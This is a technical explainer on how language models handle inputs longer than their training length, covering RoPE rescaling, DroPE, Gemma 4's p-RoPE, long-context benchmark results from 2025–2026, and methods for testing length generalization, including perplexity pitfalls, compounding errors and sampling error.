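To extend a model from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 by interpolation, a developer divides every position by four, so token 8,000 gets position 2,000. If RoPE rotates a pair of numbers by 0.001 radians per position, the pair would normally turn by 8 radians between the start of the text and token 8,000, but in pretraining it never turned by more than about 2. With interpolation, it turns by 2 radians.

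This reduces precision at short range. Neighboring tokens are a quarter of a position apart, so the fastest pair turns by 0.25 radians from each token to the next instead of one radian. The model needs some training to adapt. According to Li, the method's inventors extended models from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens with brief fine-tuning, and reported some loss of performance on inputs within the original length.

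Later methods such as NTK-aware scaling and YaRN slow the slowest pairs the most and leave the fastest almost unchanged. The fast pairs make many full turns during pretraining, so a longer text brings them no new angles. In Llama 2, however, 18 of the 64 pairs in each attention head never complete a turn within the 4,096 tokens used in pretraining, so a longer text can rotate them to angles the model hasn't seen.

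Rescaling alone is still not enough. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that heads which match tokens by content mainly use the slow pairs. To keep the angles within the range seen in training at twice the length, a method has to halve the speed of these pairs, and this changes which distant tokens the heads select. When Gelberg and colleagues applied YaRN without training on long texts, perplexity stayed level up to twice the pretraining length. But the model could not retrieve facts far from the question and did about as well as a model that received only the end of the text.

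Developers therefore follow the rescaling with training on long sequences, as Meta did for Llama 3. The company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on sequences of 256,000 tokens, the length of its target context window. Its long-context dataset held about 117 billion tokens in 35.6 million documents, an average of about 3,300 tokens per document. Long examples are therefore scarce even in a dataset collected for this purpose.

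Arcee also tested the model beyond this training length. The model had to find the fact that belongs to a given key among several such facts hidden in a long text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 0.994 at 256,000 tokens and 0.42 at one million, four times the training length. The second score is much better than LLaMA's collapse at twice its own training length, so the model shows some length generalization. But its near-perfect score is at a length Arcee trained it for. An advertised window mostly reflects the lengths used in training, and is not much evidence of how the model performs on longer inputs.

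Besides requiring more compute, training on longer sequences can reduce performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared models with different training windows and found that performance improved with longer windows at first, but tended to level off or decline once the window was 15 to 32 times the average length of the test texts.

### Encodings in current models

Like Llama 4 Scout, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, a family of open models from 2026, applies RoPE to only part of the network.

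Most layers in Gemma 4 are local, meaning each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Unfamiliar distances cannot arise in these layers, however long the input is. Every sixth layer (every fifth in the smallest model) is global and covers the whole text. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the local layers use ordinary RoPE and the global ones use p-RoPE, which rotates only a quarter of the dimension pairs.

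That quarter consists of the fastest pairs. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which describes how to run Gemma 4 on ordinary processors, gives the angle of pair *i* for a token at position *t*, in a head with vectors of size *d*:

angle = t / 1,000,000^(2i/d)

By this formula, the slowest rotating pair completes a turn in about 200 tokens, so even short training texts cover every angle of every rotating pair. The other three quarters of the pairs don't rotate and match tokens by content alone. Gemma 4 therefore has none of the slow rotations that make rescaling difficult. The report presents p-RoPE mainly as part of a package that saves memory, so better length generalization may not have been the main reason for it.

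Performance on long inputs still varies widely between models that use p-RoPE. On a retrieval test with eight related items hidden in 128,000 tokens, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 66.4, the 12-billion one 43.4, and the smallest 19.1. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 13.5. All the Gemma 4 models use p-RoPE in their global layers, so most of the difference between them must have other causes, such as size.

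Some developers now aim much higher than 128,000 tokens. The subtitle of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for instance, promises "Million-Token Context Intelligence".

### T5's successor

The T5 line no longer uses the T5 bias. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoder-decoder models from Google DeepMind that uses RoPE with position interpolation. The researchers copied the parameters of Gemma 3, a decoder-only model, rather than those of T5, into both the encoder and the decoder. They then continued pretraining on about 2 trillion tokens, with inputs and outputs of at most 16,000 tokens each.

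Zhang and colleagues tested the models on up to 128,000 tokens, eight times that length. These are the scores after pretraining on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 21.3 | 4.4 |
| T5Gemma 2, 270 million in each stack | 57.3 | 25.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| T5Gemma 2, 1 billion in each stack | 69.2 | 35.1 |
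| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 66.8 | 51.7 |
| T5Gemma 2, 4 billion in each stack | 81.7 | 57.6 |

Zhang and colleagues credit the encoder-decoder design, in which the encoder attends in both directions and only processes the input. They may be right, but T5Gemma 2 also had more training than Gemma 3 and has two stacks instead of one, and these differences could contribute too. The design is evidently not sufficient, since the first T5Gemma also had an encoder and a decoder, and its largest version, with 9 billion parameters in each, scored zero at 32,000 tokens.

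It is also unclear how much of this is length generalization. The largest model started from a Gemma 3 that already scored 51.7 at 128,000 tokens, so it probably inherited much of its ability. The smaller models are better evidence, because they started from models that could do almost nothing at that length, but they still lost about half their score between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Light instruction tuning then reduced some scores at the longest length, 128,000 tokens. On RULER, the middle model fell from 35.1 to 6.4 at that length. The largest fell from 57.6 to 39.5, though it improved slightly at 32,000 tokens. This resembles the LaMDA experiments, in which fine-tuning improved performance on short coin-flip problems and hurt it on the longest ones. The pattern is not consistent, however, since the largest model's score on a second retrieval test at 128,000 tokens rose from 39.8 to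 57.7.

### Removing the encoding after pretraining

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that models without a position encoding (NoPE models) often handle longer inputs better. But these models tend to be worse at ordinary prediction, and Gelberg and colleagues offer an explanation. If all the tokens in a text were identical, a NoPE model would spread its attention evenly in every layer, and its queries and keys would get no learning signal. Tokens in real texts differ, but a new model's vectors for them are nearly the same, so useful patterns such as "attend to the previous token" develop slowly. From the first training step, RoPE lets a model distinguish tokens at different distances.

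DroPE uses RoPE for most of pretraining, then removes it from every layer and briefly continues training at the original length so the model can adjust. In tests on models with about 500 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens with RoPE dropped for the last 2 billion, DroPE matched the perplexity of a model that kept RoPE throughout.

They then ran three retrieval tests at twice the training length. The model had to find the facts for several keys, the fact for one key among many, or all the facts that belong to one key. These are the percentages of successes in 500 trials:

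| Model | Several keys | One key among many | All facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE ranked first on all three, but it failed in more than half the trials at only double the length. These results don't support Gelberg and colleagues' description of this context extension as "seamless".

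DroPE did better on a released model, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM, which had a pretraining length of 2,048 tokens. It raised the model's score on hidden-fact retrieval from zero to 74.9, compared with 48.3 for YaRN. The gain was smaller on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose average score on three long-document tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1, compared with 21.9 for the best rescaling method.

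All these comparisons are with rescaling alone, but developers normally add training on long documents. It matters more whether DroPE can match that combination with less compute. DroPE's retraining can also be long. For SmolLM, Gelberg and colleagues used 30 to 120 billion tokens, or 5% to 20% of the original pretraining, although the model regained 95% of its short-text performance after fewer than 5 billion.

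At least one larger project has adopted the method. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose developers dropped the position encoding before the final phase of pretraining to prepare the model for very long inputs.

### Longer inputs inside the window

A model can also perform worse as its input grows, even when the input is well within its window. This isn't strictly a failure of length generalization, because training included inputs that long. But it matters more to most users, who rarely exceed a window of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

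Long inputs can make a model less accurate even when it can retrieve the information it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems, put the necessary information at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with unrelated essays. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, well within its advertised window of 128,000, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as it did without the essays, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

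Distraction by the essays is only part of the reason. Du and colleagues next masked all the filler, so that the model could attend only to the information and the question. The table gives the accuracy without filler and the change, in percentage points, with 30,000 masked tokens in between:

| Task | Llama 3.1, no filler | Change | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
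| Math word problems | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Attention cannot disperse over masked tokens, so the only remaining difference is the distance between the information and the question. This is the best evidence that position still limits models inside their context windows. Such distances probably seldom mattered in training, because unrelated documents were packed into the same sequence and most words depend on nearby text.

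Distance is only part of the explanation. In another version, Du and colleagues put up to 30,000 spaces at the start of the input and kept the information right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The relevant distances were the same as in the short problem, but the model's attention was now also spread over the spaces.

Larger commercial models were less affected. With up to 30,000 spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks and added the numbers perfectly at every length. Gemini 2.0 even improved on the math problems.

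Shortening the input helps when the model can find the relevant information. Du and colleagues had Mistral first copy out this information, then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, its accuracy on math problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### Results from 2026

Newer and larger models still lose accuracy as inputs get longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. One model showed no decline. The largest Llama 3.1 lost 26.5 points, although Meta had trained it on sequences of 128,000 tokens. Many models also invented more answers to questions about things the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did so 54% of the time, up from 42%.

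In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models at eight input lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. They averaged each model's results over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and again over lengths up to one million. The second average mostly reflects very long inputs, because about half its weight falls between 512,000 and one million tokens. For the typical model, the second average was 24.3% lower than the first, and the drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7.

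The losses depended on the task. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but the model still scored 98 at classifying new examples after reading many labeled ones. A model that could no longer handle large positions should have done badly at both, although a task with many similar examples may tolerate more errors in attention.

Some of this decline comes from truncated inputs rather than the models' handling of long text. When an input exceeded a model's advertised window, Huang and colleagues' software removed the middle before passing it to the model. The position encoding was therefore never applied to an input longer than the window, and the model may have failed because the relevant passage was missing. For models with windows below one million tokens, the results reflect both truncation and any weakness on long inputs.

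In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) distinguish finding facts from tracking state, such as working out where a ball is after a long series of cup swaps, and from learning patterns, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games. They tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

These leading models were nearly perfect at finding facts in 512,000 tokens of text, but at that length they often did no better than simple guessing strategies at tracking cups, piles of coins or orders in a market. Across all the models, scores on the new tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

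State tracking, like parity, takes more steps as the input grows, so the decline is weak evidence about position encoding. Pattern learning is a better test of length itself, because more examples should make the task easier. Some models improved at moderate lengths, but most got worse as the record grew.

Yen and colleagues gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens to write out their steps, but this helped less than one might expect. One Qwen 3.5 model listed the cup swaps one by one and ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. Doubling the allowance to about 32,000 brought little improvement. The researchers also told the models not to rely on code, which a deployed agent could use to track thousands of swaps without error.

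Two of the reasoning models in *LEAPS* did much worse than the base models they were built from. In *ATLAS*, however, the performance of reasoning models generally fell less than that of other models as inputs grew longer. *ATLAS* compared unrelated models at their recommended settings, while *LEAPS* compared versions of the same model and limited how much they could write.

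## How should a pretrained model be tested on longer inputs?

A useful test compares long inputs with short ones that require the same work. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy at 4,000 tokens could come from the extra tokens, extra reasoning steps, a longer answer or chance.

### Establish the training lengths

A tester first needs to know the training length at every stage, because the same input can be longer than one model's training sequences but not another's. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested two models with advertised windows of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1's developers had trained it on sequences of that length, while Qwen2's had trained it on 32,000 tokens and relied on extrapolation beyond that. At 64,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 88.4% and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 79.8%. Only Qwen2's score is evidence about length generalization, because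 Llama 3.1's training had covered that length. At 128,000 tokens, both models did much worse (66.6% and 53.7%), even though Llama 3.1 had been trained on sequences that long.

For a model like LaMDA, whose pretraining length Google never published, a tester can be sure only of the fine-tuning length.

According to *Learning how to Forget* (2026), the RULER software measures the length of every input with one fixed tokenizer and includes the space reserved for the answer. The model's own tokenizer may split the text differently, so it is safer to count with that tokenizer when an input is near the training limit.

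### Change one kind of length at a time

Padding, or filler text that doesn't affect the answer, can separate the number of tokens from the distance to the relevant ones. Suppose a fact and a question take 25 tokens each:

| Version | Padding before the fact | Padding between fact and question | Total tokens | Distance from fact to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Long, near | 4,000 | 0 | 4,050 | 25 |
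| Long, far | 0 | 4,000 | 4,050 | 4,025 |

The reasoning and the answer stay the same in each version. Comparing the short and near versions shows the effect of extra tokens, and comparing the near and far versions shows the effect of distance. *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) describes tests of this kind, which place two key paragraphs within 250 to 3,000 tokens of text. In one task, each paragraph describes a relation between two people, and one person appears in both.

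A tester can vary the number of steps alone by keeping the number of tokens fixed, as Anil and colleagues did with their 30-bit strings. The tester can vary the output length alone by asking for different amounts of the same result, such as the last two digits of a sum or all its digits.

However, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that padding prompts with irrelevant text made models write less reasoning before they answered. For Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred tokens of padding could shorten the reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts shortened it by 50%. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. A tester should therefore record how much the model writes at each input length.

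The content of the padding also affects the score. Hsieh and colleagues hid a fact in 256,000 tokens and asked Yi-34B to find it. Its score dropped by about 40 points when the padding consisted entirely of other facts in the same format. That version tests whether the model can ignore distractors as well as handle long inputs, so a test is worth repeating with more than one kind of padding.

### What perplexity measures on long inputs

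Perplexity needs no special test questions, but it depends on how the tester divides the text. The quickest method cuts the text into separate windows of *L* tokens, which give the average prediction a context of

(L + 1) / 2

tokens. Doubling the window from 512 to 1,024 tokens raises this average from 256.5 to 512.5. Perplexity can therefore fall even if the model ignores everything more than 512 tokens back. Press and colleagues call the lack of context at the start of a window the "early token curse". With 1,000-token windows, 10% of predictions have 100 tokens of context or less, compared with 5% for 2,000-token windows.

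A sliding window reduces this effect. The window moves forward *S* tokens at a time, and only the *S* new tokens count toward the score, so every prediction after the first window has at least *L* − *S* tokens of context. Moving one token at a time, as Press and colleagues did to check the T5 bias, gives the fairest comparison but requires a separate run of the model for every token.

*Jet-Long* (2026) uses a method that takes less compute. For each of 100 books, it measures perplexity on 1,024 tokens that follow a context of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. A tester can also keep the passage's difficulty constant by scoring the same passage every time and adding only earlier text.

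Perplexity mostly reflects nearby text, even when every prediction has enough context. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity comparable to that of models with long windows. *Giraffe* (2023) compared perplexity with line retrieval. Perplexity rose sharply when an input was far too long for a model, but within the range the model could handle, it was less sensitive than line retrieval to a loss of long-range ability. The two measures also ranked the models differently.

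Average perplexity over many tokens can also improve while the model still predicts the answer poorly. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama 2 on long arithmetic inputs. At 16,384 tokens, position interpolation lowered overall perplexity from more than 100 to 15.38. On the answer tokens alone, perplexity was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that a model would get by giving all ten digits equal probability.

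*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem can become extreme when a decoder-only Transformer copies strings of bits. Suppose the model confidently copies a certain string at every length. If the string is long enough, changing one bit barely affects the model's output, so the model wrongly writes the original bit. This error hardly affects perplexity. If the model gives the changed bit a probability of 0.001 and every other bit in the string 0.999, perplexity is 2.0 for a 10-bit string but only 1.008 for a 1,000-bit string, even though exact match is zero for both.

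A less accurate model can also have a better perplexity. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no task and always gives its answer a probability of 0.6. Its perplexity is 1.96. A second model is right 80% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is worse, at 2.53, because whenever it is wrong it has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.01.

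Veličković and colleagues found a similar conflict in practice. They trained a Transformer on parity strings of up to 16 bits and saved it every 100 training steps. On familiar lengths, the saved versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On 128-bit strings, versions with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities. Transformers usually do little better than chance on much longer parity strings, so some of the differences in accuracy may be noise.

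Perplexity is more informative when the models being compared are closely related. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes experiments that used several methods to extend the same Llama 2 model to longer inputs. Perplexity correlated well with performance on long-text tasks among these versions, but it does not correlate well across different models.

Another option is LongPPL, which scores only the tokens that distant text helps predict. A reference model predicts each token twice, once from the whole text and once from a nearby chunk. LongPPL keeps the tokens that are clearly easier to predict from the whole text, but drops any that remain hard to predict even with the whole text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) cautions that the result is often unstable for texts with fewer than 10 kept tokens.

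Ordinary perplexity is good for detecting a collapse in performance on longer inputs. Testing whether a model can use a distant fact requires questions whose answers depend on one.

### Compounding errors

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability

pᵗ

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, its exact match is 82% after 10 steps, 67% after 20 and 45% after 40. A fall from 82% to 45% is therefore not evidence that accuracy per step fell. An exact match of 20% after 40 steps would mean that average accuracy per step had dropped to 96%.

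Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s*:

steps = log s / log p

A model that is 98% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 69 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a model can complete.

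The formula needs a correction if later errors can cancel earlier ones. In parity, two wrong steps give the right final answer. With 98% accuracy per step, the final answer is right with probability (1 + 0.96ᵗ)/2, which is 83% after 10 steps and 60% after 40. The 60% looks close to guessing, even though the model's accuracy per step hasn't changed.

A better test measures each step directly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They counted a step as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Without writing out any reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was almost perfect on the first turn, but it got through 15 turns without an error in fewer than half the trials.

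Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, so that any remaining decline must come from the longer context. They then inserted wrong answers at various rates, and accuracy at turn 100 fell further, so mistakes in the models' earlier answers also made later ones worse. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Errors did not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering.

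The same control would work for scratchpads: let the model continue from its own entries in one run and from corrected entries in another.

### Baselines

The simplest baseline is chance, which is 50% for parity. An average near chance can still hide a pattern, as it did for LaMDA on parity. For questions about documents, a tester should also measure the model's accuracy without the documents. Hsieh and colleagues found that as they added irrelevant paragraphs, Yi-34B's accuracy approached what it scored with no documents.

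Truncation is a stricter baseline, in which the tester gives the model only as much of the input as fits its training length, usually the end. In Chi and colleagues' code-completion test, truncation beat the repaired model on the longest inputs. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out that truncation can also score above zero on retrieval, because the hidden fact may be in the text that was kept. If a fact is equally likely to be anywhere in 4,096 tokens, keeping 512 tokens preserves it about 12.5% of the time.

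A model trained on longer inputs shows how much a model trained on shorter ones could gain from the extra length. In Press and colleagues' sliding-window test, the T5 bias model trained on 3,072 tokens had a perplexity of 17.41 at that length. The model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity only about 0.5 higher with inputs truncated to 512 tokens, so even perfect length generalization would have improved little on truncation.

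### Seeds and sampling error

A score from a limited number of test questions is uncertain by roughly

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. This is the usual 95% margin. For an accuracy of 80%, it is about 8 percentage points with 100 questions, 4 with 400 and 2 with 1,600. Using the same questions at every length makes the comparison between lengths more precise.

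Many tests of long inputs are small because they are expensive to run. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) uses 65 RULER problems per length, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points at 80% accuracy. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a model that is right 97% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering all of 100 questions correctly.

Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 addition problems per length, which keeps the margin of error to about 3 points, far less than the differences between their ten models. Their main graph shows the best of the ten. If each run has only a 10% chance of generalizing, the best of ten will still look successful about 65% of the time. A median and range over all runs would describe the method better. Few testers can repeat a large model's pretraining, but they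 can repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds.

### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the longest input on which it meets a stated score on a stated task. The best-known version comes from RULER, which has 13 artificial tasks. In eight of them the model finds one or more hidden facts, in one it follows chains of variable assignments, in two it finds the most common words in a list, and in two it answers questions about text with irrelevant paragraphs added.

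Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples of each task at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and averaged the scores over the tasks. They set the threshold at 85.6%, the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 4,000 tokens. These are some of their results:

| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Score there | Score at twice that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 87.0% | 81.2% |
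| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 128,000 | 32,000 | 87.4% | 84.7% |
| GradientAI's Llama 3 (70 billion) | 1 million | 16,000 | 90.8% | 85.4% |
| DBRX | 32,000 | 8,000 | 93.8% | 83.6% |

These lengths depend heavily on the threshold. GradientAI's model scored 0.2 points below it at 32,000 tokens, which is within the sampling error of up to 0.9 points for 6,500 examples. Lowering the threshold by one point would double the effective length of both this model and Llama 3.1.

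A single threshold also mixes general ability with the effect of length. The 7-billion-parameter LWM scored 82.3% at 4,000 tokens, so its effective length was below 4,000. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an effective length of 64,000, but at 128,000 tokens the two models scored almost the same, at 65.0% and 66.6%. The scores at every length are therefore more useful than the effective length alone.

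Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge other limits of RULER. They don't report how scores depend on the position of the relevant fact, and they could not verify that the artificial tasks predict performance on realistic ones. They also chose tasks that most models already did well on at 4,000 tokens.

By 2026, RULER had become too easy for the leading models at its original lengths. *Trained Agentic Context Management* calls it "largely saturated" and adds OOLONG-synth, a 2025 benchmark on which those models can still improve. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) runs RULER at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens and combines it with harder tests. BABILong hides the facts for short reasoning problems in up to a million tokens of book text. One version of Counting-Stars includes wrong numbers that the text later corrects. AA-LCR has only 100 questions, which require reasoning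 across several real documents totaling about 100,000 tokens.

The way models receive long inputs has also changed. Belcak and colleagues stored the input as files, let a model read selected parts and regularly replaced its growing history with a shorter version. Leading models lost little or no accuracy with contexts of roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. A high score on a 500,000-token task therefore no longer proves that a model can attend to 500,000 tokens, so test reports should also give the longest input that the model processed in a single run.

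### A test plan for a T5-type model

Suppose a developer has pretrained a T5-type model on sequences of at most 512 tokens and wants to know whether it can answer questions about 4,096-token documents. Each test problem could be a chain of statements, such as "Ana's code is 4821. Ben has the same code as Ana.", followed by the question "What is Ben's code?"

1. Write blocks of about 200 tokens, each with eight different codes and a chain of one, two, four or six statements to follow. Add unrelated statements to keep the blocks equally long. Every answer is a four-digit code, so the output length never changes.
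2. Fine-tune the model on inputs of up to 512 tokens and chains of up to four statements, with ordinary text as padding. Repeat this with five seeds. For comparison, fine-tune another five models on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens.
3. Test all the models on 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Put the question at the end and the block either just before it ("near") or at the start ("far"). Use the same 400 problems for each chain length in every version.
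4. Repeat the long tests with only the last 512 tokens. In the near version these contain everything the model needs, so the full input should do at least as well. Choosing one of the eight codes at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

The possible results at 4,096 tokens have different explanations:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is the same as at 512 tokens, near and far | The model generalizes to this length on this task. |
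| Near and far fall by the same amount | The extra tokens are the problem. Dispersed attention is likely, and a lower softmax temperature would test this. |
| Only far falls | Distance is the problem. In T5 this points to the encoder, because the decoder's cross-attention has no position bias. |
| Six-statement chains fail even at 512 tokens | The model did not learn a procedure that extends to more steps. |
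| Longer chains do worse, but at the same rate as at 512 tokens | Errors are compounding normally. |
| The models fine-tuned on 4,096 tokens also fail | The task is too hard for this model or needs more training, so the test says little about length generalization. |
| The five seeds give very different scores | Success depends on the training run, and more test problems will not settle the matter. |

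Several of these can occur together. If accuracy on four-statement chains falls from 92% at 512 tokens to 66% at 4,096, accuracy per statement has dropped from about 98% to 90%, so compounding alone can't explain the decline. Comparing the near and far versions then shows whether distance is responsible. A complete result might read "effective context length 2,048 tokens for four-statement chains, far version, at a threshold of 85%, median of five fine-tuning runs".
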